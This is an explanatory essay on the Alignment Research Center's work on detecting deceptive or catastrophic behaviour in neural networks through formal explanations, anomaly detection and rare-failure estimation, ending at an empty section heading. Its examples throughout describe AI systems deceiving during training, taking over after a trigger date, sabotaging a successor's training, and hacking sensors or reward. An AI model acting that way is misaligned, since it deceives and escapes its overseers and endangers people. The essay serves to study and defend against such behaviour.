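If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms did not stay where they were. The picture looks the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. If the robber instead feeds the cameras a false image, the explanation fails because the cameras are no longer picking up light from the diamond. Christiano thinks it fails even for a replica that is perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement behind. If a robber's actions somehow left the usual explanation intact, Christiano thinks they could plausibly be defined as not stealing the diamond.

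In 2024 Christiano and colleagues restated the test using G, their hypothetical heuristic estimator. Let L be the model's loss, which is low when its output looks good. Without any arguments, G knows nothing about the model's structure and should treat it as a network with random weights, so it expects a high loss. Researchers look for a set of arguments Π that brings G's estimate of the average loss on trusted data down to a low value. For a new input *x*\*, they then compare the model's actual loss with

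G(L(*x*\*) | Π)

If the actual loss and G's estimate of it are both low, the usual reasons explain the good result. If the actual loss is low but G's estimate is high, the model has done well for some reason that Π leaves out, and the program flags the input. For example, a financial assistant might normally score well because it invests sensibly, but score well on one input because it has laundered money in a way the score doesn't detect.

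The proposals in the ELK report failed because an honest reporter and one that imitates human beliefs could get the same score in training. MAD avoids this problem because it doesn't need a reporter. People only have to supply data they trust, without labelling examples of sophisticated tampering or working out which part of the model represents the diamond. But MAD is more limited than a reporter, because it only tests whether a prediction is normal and can't answer other questions in English.

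One commenter suspected that a second AI would have to judge the first, and would then need its own judge. Christiano, replying as paulfchristiano (2022), said no second AI was involved. The program searches for an explanation, and then for a part of it that fits the trusted data but not the new case. A computer can check the results of both searches efficiently, so he expected the searches to be easier to align than a system that judges what is weird.

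### When there are many reasons

A real model probably predicts diamonds for many reasons at once, and the trusted data may include a little tampering that nobody noticed. A good explanation would then include tampering, so it would also account for a prediction that depends on tampering. The Alignment Research Center therefore tests parts of the explanation as well as the whole.

Suppose that in the trusted data, 60% of the predicted diamonds appear because no robber came, 39.9% because a guard stopped one, and 0.1% because of unnoticed tampering. The program has no way to identify the bad reasons, but people are confident that bad reasons account for less than 0.5% of the cases. So the program treats any set of reasons as plausibly good if it covers at least 99.5% of the cases. "No robber" and "guard" together cover 99.9%, so they qualify without "tampering". Any set that leaves out either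 "no robber" or "guard" covers too few cases to qualify.

For each new prediction, the program looks for a plausibly good set that fails to explain it. If the prediction depends on tampering, the set containing only "no robber" and "guard" fails, and the program flags the plan. If the prediction depends on a guard, every plausibly good set explains it, and the plan passes. This works only if part of an explanation resembles a few terms picked from a sum, because the test would be uninformative if the program could accept or reject individual cases at will.

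The test can also flag harmless plans. Suppose a billion equally common mechanisms make objects look stable, and the allowance for bad reasons is one in a billion. The program can then leave out any one mechanism, so it flags every input that depends on a single mechanism. Christiano thought this was manageable because people could set a smaller allowance or ask for plans that draw on the usual mix of reasons.

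Christiano was more worried about plans that are good but new. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted data, a clever defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the program would flag both. He suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, both sensors read normally because the diamond is safe, but when a robber fakes both readings, they agree only because of the robber.

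In the refined test, the program looks for a part of the explanation that covers the trusted data and each sensor's reading on the new input, then checks whether this part also has to account for the agreement between the sensors. After a successful defence it does, because both readings depend on the diamond being safe, and the trusted data already link the diamond's safety to the agreement. After tampering, the part can include "the robber faked the camera" and "the robber faked the plate" but leave out the claim that the robber caused them to agree, so the agreement stays unexplained and the program flags the plan.

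The same distinction applies outside the vault example. When a commenter asked how MAD could approve a new cancer cure, Paul Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not stay healthy for the normal one. He was less confident in the two-sensor method than in the general direction of the research.

### The same test on a deceptive model

Christiano's example of deceptive alignment is a model that predicts videos but whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After its release, it decides that false predictions would help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model are active in both cases, so looking for unfamiliar activity isn't enough.

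ARC hopes the explanations for honest answers and lies will still differ. In training, the model's answers change because its beliefs about the videos change, while its decision to be honest stays the same. A partial explanation can therefore replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for every answer in the trusted data. When the model decides to lie, this partial explanation no longer accounts for its answer, and the program flags the answer.

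Filan put a harder version to Xu. Every day the model reviews the same plan, which is to behave until day 50 and then take over. On day 50 it follows the plan as usual, so its reasoning isn't obviously new. Xu answered that any explanation of its good behaviour has to include that the check "is it before day 50?" was always true in training. On day 50 the check is false, which contradicts the explanation. The program can flag this even if nobody can tell what the model will do next.

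But a rule against any change in what stayed constant during training would also flag a model the first time its input contains a date in a new year. Xu separates two situations. If new inputs come from the same source as the trusted data, false alarms stay rare. With a million trusted cases, a harmless feature that appeared in none of them should turn up only about once in a million new inputs. If the world has changed since training, that guarantee no longer holds, and the program needs a notion of "same mechanism" broad enough to include adding larger numbers than before, but not lying for the first time.

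When the program flags an output, people can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano acknowledged that this might not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be a disaster, or if people can't judge the flagged case.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

MAD examines a suspicious output after it appears, while ARC's other main use for explanations is meant to find the danger beforehand. In ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024), Xu describes a powerful engineering assistant that suggests an action for each project and must never suggest one that leads to something like a doomsday device. A second program, the catastrophe detector, can recognise most such actions, but running it on everything the assistant produces after release would take too much computation.

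Write M for the model, D for a distribution of inputs, and C for the detector, which returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Low probability estimation is the task of efficiently estimating

Pr[C(M(*x*)) = 1], for *x* drawn from D,

when the probability is too small to measure by sampling. If someone runs the model on *n* inputs and the true probability is far below 1/*n*, the count will almost always be zero. A zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, although the difference may decide whether the model is safe to release. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that even rare failures will occur when people query a model billions of times a day.

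Adversarial training, the usual remedy, fixes only the failures that a red team can find, and some may be impossible to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. Suppose one hash is an instruction that causes a catastrophe. A red team looking for an input that produces that hash can do little except guess, and would need about 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

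Estimating the probability is easy, however. If we treat the hash as random, each digit is like a fair coin toss, so the chance of getting the dangerous hash is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If every hash that begins with 40 zeros were dangerous, the estimate would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and a model that answered a billion queries a day would fail about once every three years. Neither estimate requires an example of the failure or proves that a dangerous input exists. In the first case, the function might never produce the dangerous hash. The Alignment Research Center wants to select models for which nobody can explain, even hypothetically, how they would behave catastrophically. This test is stricter than failing to find an example.

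For a trained network, the estimate would come from structure inside the model. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if an action is extreme in 20 ways at once, and researchers find the model feature responsible for each. If the features are independent and each is active on one input in a hundred, the chance that all 20 are active at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

The Alignment Research Center described a way to automate this. The method treats the model and the detector as one long network and starts with an approximate description of the inputs, such as the average of each number and how the numbers vary together. A program then works out a similar description for each layer, and the last description gives the chance that the detector reports a catastrophe. ARC considered the method too simple. If two layers compute the same complicated yes-or-no answer and a third compares the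 results, they always match. But a program that describes one layer at a time may discard the information about how they were computed and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried a related idea on small language models. They recorded a model's internal state on about 65,000 inputs, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part as if the parts were independent. This produced more than four billion artificial states. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that search for inputs producing the rare output.

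If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower it. This is essentially adversarial training when the method searches for failing inputs. Methods that estimate from structure allow a new kind of training, which can remove a failure that nobody has managed to trigger.

### How a rough estimate could expose deception

Computing such probabilities exactly is intractable in general, so an accurate estimate is often infeasible. ARC thinks a rough one could still reveal a deceptively aligned model. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so an honest model is extremely unlikely to take one by chance. A deceptive model is looking for an opportunity to take one, and even if it is very good at recognising tests, it will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. Its probability of catastrophe may be tiny but should be much higher than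 an honest model's.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. To catch a model like this, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to every input the model might receive after release. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model could not satisfy it by accident. A red team's search can also serve as the distribution. Even if the team never finds a failure, its method of producing inputs has some chance of finding one, and a program can try to estimate that chance.

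This would miss a model that misbehaves only after a particular event that it can predict and the testers cannot, such as a certain cryptographic puzzle being solved. To cover such cases, the estimate has to use all the model's knowledge of its future inputs, which brings back the problem of getting knowledge out of the model.

The detector has a similar weakness. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker but trusted AI as the detector, give it extra time, and let it question the stronger model and run its own experiments. But a much smarter model might know of an action that the weaker one would never recognise as catastrophic. ARC hoped to use MAD to distinguish harmless actions from those the model chose because they look harmless.

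### Safe distillation, and how the uses fit together

Safe distillation involves a slow model that people trust to behave well in new situations and a fast, untrusted model that does the same job. The two give similar answers on ordinary inputs, and Christiano and colleagues propose finding a set of arguments that explains why. For a new input, they would run only the fast model, record its internal calculations, and use the estimator to predict the slow model's answer from that record and the explanation. The estimate will match the fast model's answer if the reason for the agreement still holds, but may differ if it doesn't, so that people can avoid relying on a fast model that has gone wrong.

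In October 2024 the Alignment Research Center published an overview that organises these uses around two problems, ELK and alignment robustness. Solving ELK could also improve training by letting the reward depend on the model's latent knowledge. Alignment robustness means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want when its inputs are unlike those in training. Deceptive alignment is the standard example of a robustness failure.

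| Use | What the explanation covers | What the program estimates | Problem it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Why the model does well on trusted data | Whether the same reasons account for a new result | ELK, and also alignment robustness |
| Safe distillation | Why a fast model agrees with a slow, trusted one | What the slow model would say about a new input | ELK, when people can formally specify the knowledge they want |
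| Low probability estimation | How the model could come to cause a catastrophe | How likely that is | Alignment robustness |

The division isn't strict. In the vault, for instance, even a skilled robber might trip a weak tampering detector one time in a trillion. If researchers could estimate that chance and train the system to reduce it, the system might learn to protect its sensors even with no sophisticated attacks in its training data.

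### The 2026 pipeline

By June 2026, ARC's plan had shifted towards estimating catastrophes. Mike Winer, a researcher there, described the plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, speaking only for himself. He has a background in statistical physics, according to MATS's *Michael Winer (Mike)*.

During training, a program detects new structure as it forms in the model's weights and turns it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator works out the model's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unseen outputs resemble seen ones. Given the advice and a description of the inputs, it estimates the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers then train the model to lower that probability until it is acceptably small. The estimate would cover direct dangers, such as a coup, and indirect ones, such as a model sabotaging its successor's training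 so that the successor carries out a coup.

The estimator has to follow the model through training, because the finished weights may be too hard to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were equally opaque, analysing them after training would be hopeless. But each new fact or rule of thumb has to enter the weights at some point during training, and it can be added to the estimator's advice then. If the model later plans a catastrophe using a fact of chemistry that no person knows, the advice should include that fact too. Winer accepts, as a loose description, that this amounts to training a second model that people know to be honest. He expects developers, for economic reasons, to use this second model to align the ordinary network and then release the ordinary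 network.

He lists five ingredients.

1. **Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation.** This is the most advanced part. ARC has an algorithm for a simple type of network that, averaged over random weights, estimates the mean output more cheaply than sampling does.
2. **Tools that detect structure and turn it into advice.** The idea is among ARC's oldest, but Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC's best guess is that advice should take the form of compressed descriptions of the model, such as a short program that could have produced it.
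3. **A way to handle real inputs.** The estimators work with inputs that have a precise mathematical description, and nobody has one for the questions people ask a chatbot. Winer would learn about these questions by sampling, because gradient descent may have shaped a model to fool people, but nothing has shaped the questions that way. ARC has barely begun on this, though he thinks it now consists of well-defined technical problems.
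4. **Something to align to.** Training needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, even if it is too slow to use directly. Winer prefers one that defers to the user's future judgement on hard questions without rewarding the AI for manipulating that judgement. He calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and expects that ARC won't be able to test its methods for years.
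5. **Mechanistic anomaly detection.** Winer marks this as optional and says it is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and he can't explain how it would work.

MAD was central to ARC's plan in 2022. It is now optional, which makes the fourth ingredient harder. A system trained to produce good outcomes can also score well by hacking the cameras that record them, and Winer names MAD as a possible way to distinguish good outcomes from hacked recordings. If MAD never works, the scoring function will have to make that distinction some other way, and ARC has hardly started work on the scoring function.

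## Did ARC give up the premise?

The 2026 pipeline begins by detecting structure in a model's weights, which seems far from the original plan of training opaque models safely without reading them. Nobody appears to have argued at length in print that ARC abandoned Christiano's premise or that ARC kept it, so both cases have to be pieced together from ARC's documents and Christiano's statements.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on abstraction, came closest to describing a break. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* he wrote that by early 2022 he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had all converged on roughly the same problem, which he said could be called either abstraction or ontology identification. He thought interpretability researchers were quickly converging on it too. This puts Christiano among people who study how models represent the world, some months before ARC published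 anything on heuristic arguments. But Wentworth didn't claim that Christiano had given up an earlier position, and ontology identification was already the core difficulty in the ELK report of December 2021.

### The case for a break

ARC has dropped most of the approaches it proposed in its 2021 ELK report, describing them in its 2024 overview as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". On its website, ARC now describes its research as producing formal mechanistic explanations of what networks do, and says its immediate aim is to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling does.

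Christiano's diagnosis of the problem seems to have changed as well. In 2016 he worried that nobody could turn the owners' wishes into a reward that a computer could calculate, a problem that would remain even if the network were perfectly transparent. In August 2026 he wrote that he and many others think the incomprehensibility of networks is at the root of the alignment problem. When a model fails, nobody can tell from its activations that something has gone wrong, so people have to wait to see whether anything terrible happens.

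He also criticised his 2016 argument. He was mostly proud of it, but thought he had focused too much on developing new methods and underrated scientific understanding. He now thinks scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work.

ARC also depends on explanations, whereas Christiano's earlier schemes did not obviously depend on transparency. In 2018 transparency was one of three techniques he hoped would complement each other, and he described himself as an outsider who worked on none of them. The plan in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from late 2022, needs all three of its parts. Researchers must define explanations formally, find sufficiently specific ones, and check whether a particular output occurs because of a particular explanation. ARC conceded that this "effectively requires interpretability progress".

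The same post gives a deliberately simple example in which a model predicts that a human face will appear on camera, and researchers find one neuron that represents whether a person is standing there. They check that the neuron fires when a person should be present and that faces appear in the predicted video when it fires. Finding the neuron is the hard part of explaining why the model predicts faces, and it also lets a program distinguish a real person from a doctored picture. Real models probably don't have such a neuron, but however they represent a person's presence, an interpretability researcher and ARC's program both have to find that representation.

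One ARC researcher, who left in January 2025, used to tell others in the field that the job was basically mechanistic interpretability done in a more principled way, which might be easier to scale and automate. Christiano wrote in 2026 that the most ambitious interpretability research is quite similar to ARC's agenda.

### The case for continuity

Looking inside the model was part of Christiano's plans long before ARC existed. In 2016 he saw it as the natural way to address the problem of informed oversight, and in 2018 he included it among three techniques. In 2019 AI Impacts reported that he was still optimistic about it.

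Other researchers also combined amplification with inspection. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes five schemes based on amplification, each paired with some check for catastrophic behaviour. In the simplest, a person working with copies of the model uses transparency tools and adversarial attacks to check it for deception whenever the target it is learning to imitate changes. In another, training rewards the model both for imitating the overseer and for lowering the overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If a program calculated that probability from the model's weights instead, this would be close to the final training step in ARC's 2026 pipeline.

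Hubinger wanted frequent checks because a model that had already become deceptive might hide its deception from a later inspection. He warned that the schemes' proponents might not endorse his versions of them. Christiano commented on the paper, so he knew of the pairing, but this doesn't show that he thought it necessary.

ARC also still wants to align ordinary networks trained by gradient descent, and it wants to find explanations for them while they train. Christiano expects the changes between today's AI and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. His reasons for starting now closely follow the 2016 argument.

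He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Efforts to shape how models generalise could all fail together if very capable models do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details. Monitoring could fail once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. Better tests might reveal a misaligned model without giving anyone a way to fix it.

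If this happened, Christiano thinks slowing down would probably give people months or years more, and immediate threats would take up much of their attention. He also doesn't expect the failures themselves to suggest a solution. A model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward could start trying to take over the US government just by becoming smarter. The new ideas therefore have to come from work done in advance, and he calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan if "more prosaic methods" fail.

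"Prosaic" has changed its meaning since 2016, so that phrase doesn't show that ARC has left prosaic alignment behind. The word then described AI systems built without new ideas about intelligence, whereas in 2026 Christiano used it for familiar ways of aligning them, such as monitoring. An unfamiliar way of aligning an ordinary network still fits the 2016 programme, whose aim was to find new ideas about alignment.

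ARC similarly distinguishes its method from its goal. On its website, it calls formal explanation the most promising approach to its broader agenda and refers readers to the ELK report for that agenda. One account of ARC's work in an online discussion described people writing algorithms that solve ELK using heuristic arguments, then looking for cases where the algorithms do the wrong thing. This is still the builder-breaker game, applied to a different kind of proposal.

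### From widened attacks to low probability estimation

Christiano's 2018 work on verification also leads fairly directly to ARC's work on rare failures. He had suggested letting an adversary attack a model with imaginary situations as well as real inputs, so that the adversary would not have to find an input that triggers the failure. ARC's overview describes low probability estimation in much the same way. It proposes to "relax" the search for an input that produces the rare output, and to look instead for an explanation of how the model could hypothetically produce that output. The overview also refers to an earlier discussion that called such failures "malign", the word Christiano used in 2018.

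The network whose two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, always add up to zero shows how close the ideas are. It fails the 2018 test if the certificate records only that each number lies between −1 and 1. Given only those ranges, a heuristic estimator might treat *a* and *b* as independent and every value as equally likely. The possible pairs then fill a square of area 4, and the dangerous pairs, whose sum exceeds 1, fill a corner triangle of area 1/2, so the estimated probability of disaster is 1/8. If the estimator is also given the fact that *b* = −*a*, the estimate falls to 0.

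The two methods differ in what they conclude about a model when nobody can rule out an imaginary attack.

| Model | Widened attacks (2018) | Low probability estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous if *a* + *b* exceeds 1 | Fails until somebody tracks the link between *a* and *b* | 1/8, then 0 once the link is known |
| Outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and one hash is dangerous | Fails unless somebody can rule out that hash | 2⁻²⁵⁶ |
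| Turns dangerous on seeing a factor of RSA-2048 | Fails if the adversary may propose that the model sees one | About 2⁻¹⁰²³, if the factor could appear only by chance |

The last figure assumes that each of the two factors has 1,024 binary digits and that the model sees one random number of that length.

Replacing pass or fail with a probability makes it easier to choose the set of imaginary attacks, a problem Christiano had not solved in 2018. A far-fetched attack can stay in the set because it hardly affects the result, so the hash model passes.

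But the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 also passes, although the 2018 adversary could expose it by supposing the factors had appeared. To catch it, ARC's estimate would have to use the model's information about its future inputs. Low probability estimation therefore develops the 2018 idea but loses one of its advantages.

ARC's plan also keeps an overseer, but in a smaller role. In 2018 an amplified overseer had to recognise catastrophes, and in the plan a slow, trusted AI does this. The overseer no longer has to explain how the model might cause a catastrophe.

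### Which readings survive

On the early-start reading, the premise is that research can begin before anyone knows how advanced AI will think. Christiano clearly still believes this, since his case for joining ARC in 2026 depends on it. His remark about underrating scientific understanding concerns how the field should divide its effort and doesn't retract the premise. He contrasts scientific understanding with developing new methods, and says a bit of effort should still go to the most promising new methods. He presents ARC's work as one of these, so the remark is poor evidence that ARC gave in to the demand for understanding.

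Christiano now firmly rejects the behaviour-only reading, that inputs and outputs are enough to make a scheme safe. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but a model may respond by trying harder to avoid the penalty while still seeking reward. An AI with ambitious long-term goals could be worse even though it looks better in tests, because appearing aligned would help it get people to use it widely. Christiano thinks no form of behavioural training would penalise either kind of model for what is wrong with it.

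This would be a reversal if he had once relied on behaviour alone, but he had already seen why outputs might not be enough when he published his supposedly abandoned case for prosaic alignment in November 2016. In March of that year, he had described the informed oversight problem and the remedy of showing the overseer how the agent reached its answer. The basic amplification loop does offer some evidence that he relied on behaviour alone, because it trains each model on a team's answers and doesn't require anyone to look inside it.

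### Whether an unreadable explanation counts as understanding

Whether ARC gave up the unread-model reading is harder to settle. On this reading, a scheme can be safe even if no human understands the trained model. People who agree on everything ARC has done can still disagree about the answer, because they mean different things by "understanding".

Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the explanations ARC wants are not meant to make sense to a human. If a model behaves well only because it believes it is in training, a person might summarize the explanation that way, but the explanation itself would be a "giant bag of numbers", with no label on the ones that represented that belief.

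He expected such an explanation to be about as large as the model, or somewhat larger. His best comparison was to a proof that a model has a certain behaviour. He said people regard a proof as a good explanation even if nobody can follow it.

ARC deliberately departed from ordinary interpretability research. In the talk *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors*, Christiano (2023) said that such research usually aims for informal human understanding, which makes its results hard to evaluate and raises doubts about whether it can scale.

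One could argue that this still counts as understanding because it serves the same purpose. An engineer who understands a bridge can predict what would happen under a heavier load, and ARC hopes a program with the right explanation could predict what a model would do in new circumstances. Christiano seems drawn to this view. His list of ARC's goals in 2026 includes answering questions that sampling cannot settle but that should be straightforward for anyone who "understood" the model (the quotation marks are his).

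There are good reasons to resist it. If the program raises an alarm, people may not be able to tell from the explanation what the model is planning. A reader also couldn't spot a mistake that the formal definition had let through, the way an engineer might notice that a calculation ignored the wind. ARC itself mentions one use of understanding that its explanations would probably not support, called retargeting the search. This means finding the part of a model that searches for ways to reach a goal and giving it a different goal. ARC thinks that would require solving interpretability in a qualitatively different sense.

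People would understand how the explanations work in general, which Christiano calls the rules of the game. They would know what counts as an explanation, how a program searches for one and how it checks whether one still holds. They would have to trust those rules when no person could check the result by reading it.

Amplification required similar trust, because H relied on a team of AI assistants to understand the later models. But the team divided its work into questions that a person could handle and answered them in words. Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast that automating interpretability by copying what humans do is fine as long as the work divides into human-sized pieces, and that a large model might be too messy to divide this way. ARC's explanations are meant to work even for such a model. They therefore require people to understand less about the model than amplification did,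 but much more about explanations.

This makes it hard to argue that ARC gave up the premise, if the premise is that the trained model can go unread. Neither approach needs a person to understand the model, and if a machine's understanding counts too, both approaches need it. By 2019 Christiano already wanted an overseer that knew everything the model knew, and he expected to give it the model's weights to help it find out. In this wider sense of understanding, the important change came between 2016 and 2019, before ARC existed, when it was no longer enough for the overseer to be smarter than the model.

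Even if the premise survives, ARC did give up the expectation that people could ask questions about the machine's understanding and get answers, and that is a real loss. An amplified overseer or the reporter in the ELK report could answer follow-up questions in English, but a heuristic explanation can't.

### Did the ELK counterexamples force the turn?

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ELK counterexamples led ARC to study explanations. The ELK report, published in December 2021, described a possible failure for each strategy it considered, and ARC's first paper on heuristic arguments followed eleven months later.

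But these failures count as refutations only under ARC's worst-case rule, because they showed what training could produce, not what it would usually produce. A group with a different rule could have read the same report and trained reporters to see which kind it got.

Even under the worst-case rule, the counterexamples did not clearly defeat the penalty on computation time, and Christiano still thought the whole problem had about even odds of being solved.

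The new plan did not come with a better guarantee either. In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted that it had no simple intuitive story for why finding explanations should be tractable, and named this as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. It still expected to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its research on that part, because the question is much easier to discuss once somebody has defined what an explanation is. If ARC had considered only the worst-case rule, it would have had little reason to prefer a plan whose hardest step had no worst-case argument.

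The plan was attractive mainly because it could turn a conceptual problem into a search problem. With a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, a computer can score each candidate and look for a better one. The ELK report never found a score that favoured the honest reporter for every model. A search problem can still be impossibly hard, but researchers can say what would count as solving it.

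ARC foresaw the objection that this was a "shell game" that only moved the hard part of alignment into "finding explanations". According to AI Impacts, MIRI had made much the same complaint about Christiano's earlier proposals. ARC replied that people traditionally saw alignment as hard partly because they could not even define what they wanted, so reducing it to a well-posed search would remove part of the difficulty, even if the search proved intractable. This is a fair answer for research meant to clarify the problem, but it would not reassure somebody who has to decide whether to release a model.

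The plan to explain models formally also offered more if it failed. Even if nobody could find explanations for every model, ARC might still have algorithms that worked on many real ones, and interpretability researchers would have a precise goal and a way to measure progress toward it. A failed strategy for training reporters offered less, because a reporter that passes every available test may still be the wrong one.

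The counterexamples therefore made explanations more attractive to ARC but did not force it to pursue them. It is unclear how much they mattered, because the 2024 overview mentions the abandoned approaches without giving reasons. ARC's working notes from 2022, and its assessments of the ELK contest entries, could show whether one counterexample ended the work on reporters or whether that work lapsed because heuristic arguments looked better. If Christiano said in a draft or letter from 2016 whether amplification could succeed without any access to a model's internals, that would settle whether he ever held the behaviour-only reading. He has also promised to write more about why ARC might succeed, and it would be most useful if he said which of the ELK strategies, if any, he would go back to if the search for explanations failed.

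## Do explanations exist, and can they be found efficiently?

Christiano wrote in August 2026 that ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that people can find such explanations for neural networks without too much computation, which he thinks is less likely than not. The first could be true and the second false, because a short explanation might exist that no feasible search would find.

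Christiano's evidence for the first bet comes from mathematics and physics. Suppose somebody simulates balls on a pool table, expects them to spread out evenly, and finds more of them on one side. Or suppose a search program that should solve 1% of a set of puzzles solves 99%. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to roughly match the result. This record is encouraging, but it mostly covers systems simple enough for people to study by hand. Christiano thinks a model with trillions of parameters differs from them only in complexity.

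### Outrageous coincidences

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why his colleagues confidently believe some statements that nobody has proved. His answer was the no-coincidence principle, which is that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there would be an explanation that mathematicians could state and find convincing. Nobody has seen a hint of such an explanation, so mathematicians expect 10%.

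The reason need not be a proof. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in a certain sense the primes that leave 3 are more common. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about primes.

Eric Neyman gave the principle an exact form in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). This version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so two different inputs never give the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. C has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

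This property would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that scrambled its inputs at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. If these chances are independent, the probability that it never happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output, so we expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The probability that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns *n* final zeros into *n* final ones.

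The conjecture is that some program V can check explanations of this kind. V takes a circuit C and a string of advice π as input and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. V must meet two conditions.

- For every circuit C with the property P, some π makes V accept, and the length of this π is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

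V resembles a proof checker but can make some mistakes. If it could never accept a circuit that lacked the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a puzzle of a very general kind has no solution, there is a short proof of that. The connection is that any circuit that answers yes or no can be used to build a reversible circuit that flips its own last *n* digits whenever the answer is no. The new circuit has the property P exactly when the old one never answers yes. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, so ARC needed the weaker condition.

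The weaker condition also suits the kind of explanation ARC wants. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* digits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. It then has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. The circuits that have P share no further structure that an explanation could point out, so V must accept them based on the unchanged digits alone. V will then also accept the other 63%, which look the same but lack P.

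Two earlier versions of the conjecture failed. The first was about circuits that output 1 on every input. Many random circuits do this, and V could check for it by trying a few inputs, with no need for an explanation. The second was about circuits with 2*n* inputs and *n* outputs that never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer helps V, but random circuits of this kind still do not behave like random functions. Random reversible circuits seem to behave like random functions, though this is also a conjecture.

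### The conjecture since 2025

No one seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that if it is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a particular V that very probably works. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that networks have explanations and change its research direction. Neyman has discussed the conjecture with a few professors of theoretical computer science, and says many people in the field think it is false.

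The personal notes in *refuting NCP* record attempts to break earlier versions of the principle, but their author later marked those attempts as not counting. The author expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but not in general. ARC had found one such case before it turned to reversible circuits. When it tried the principle on the number of triangles in random graphs, the principle held only because graphs of that kind were not rich enough to be interesting.

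The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* explores whether it matters. It proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms of itself. This could have counted against the conjecture, since a strong enough form would approach NP = coNP. However, Hilton found the amplified form plausible and said that deriving it without the extra assumption would not much lower his confidence in the conjecture. A reply under the post also questioned whether there was any reason to believe the extra assumption.

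John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson brought the question closer to machine learning with a paper on wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture. They studied how correlations in random networks fade with depth. A version of the conjecture for networks would need results like this, because nobody can call a network's behaviour surprising without knowing how a network with no special structure would behave. The Shallow Review's survey page *Heuristic explanations* lists the paper among the outputs of this research.

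The conjecture about circuits doesn't imply anything about language models. One commenter told ARC that it should show that the abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants, that a trained network's low error has an explanation. No one has shown this yet. A refutation would hurt ARC more than a proof would help it, because ARC chose reversible circuits as a simple and natural case, and a proof would not show how to find the advice.

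### Doing at least as well as sampling

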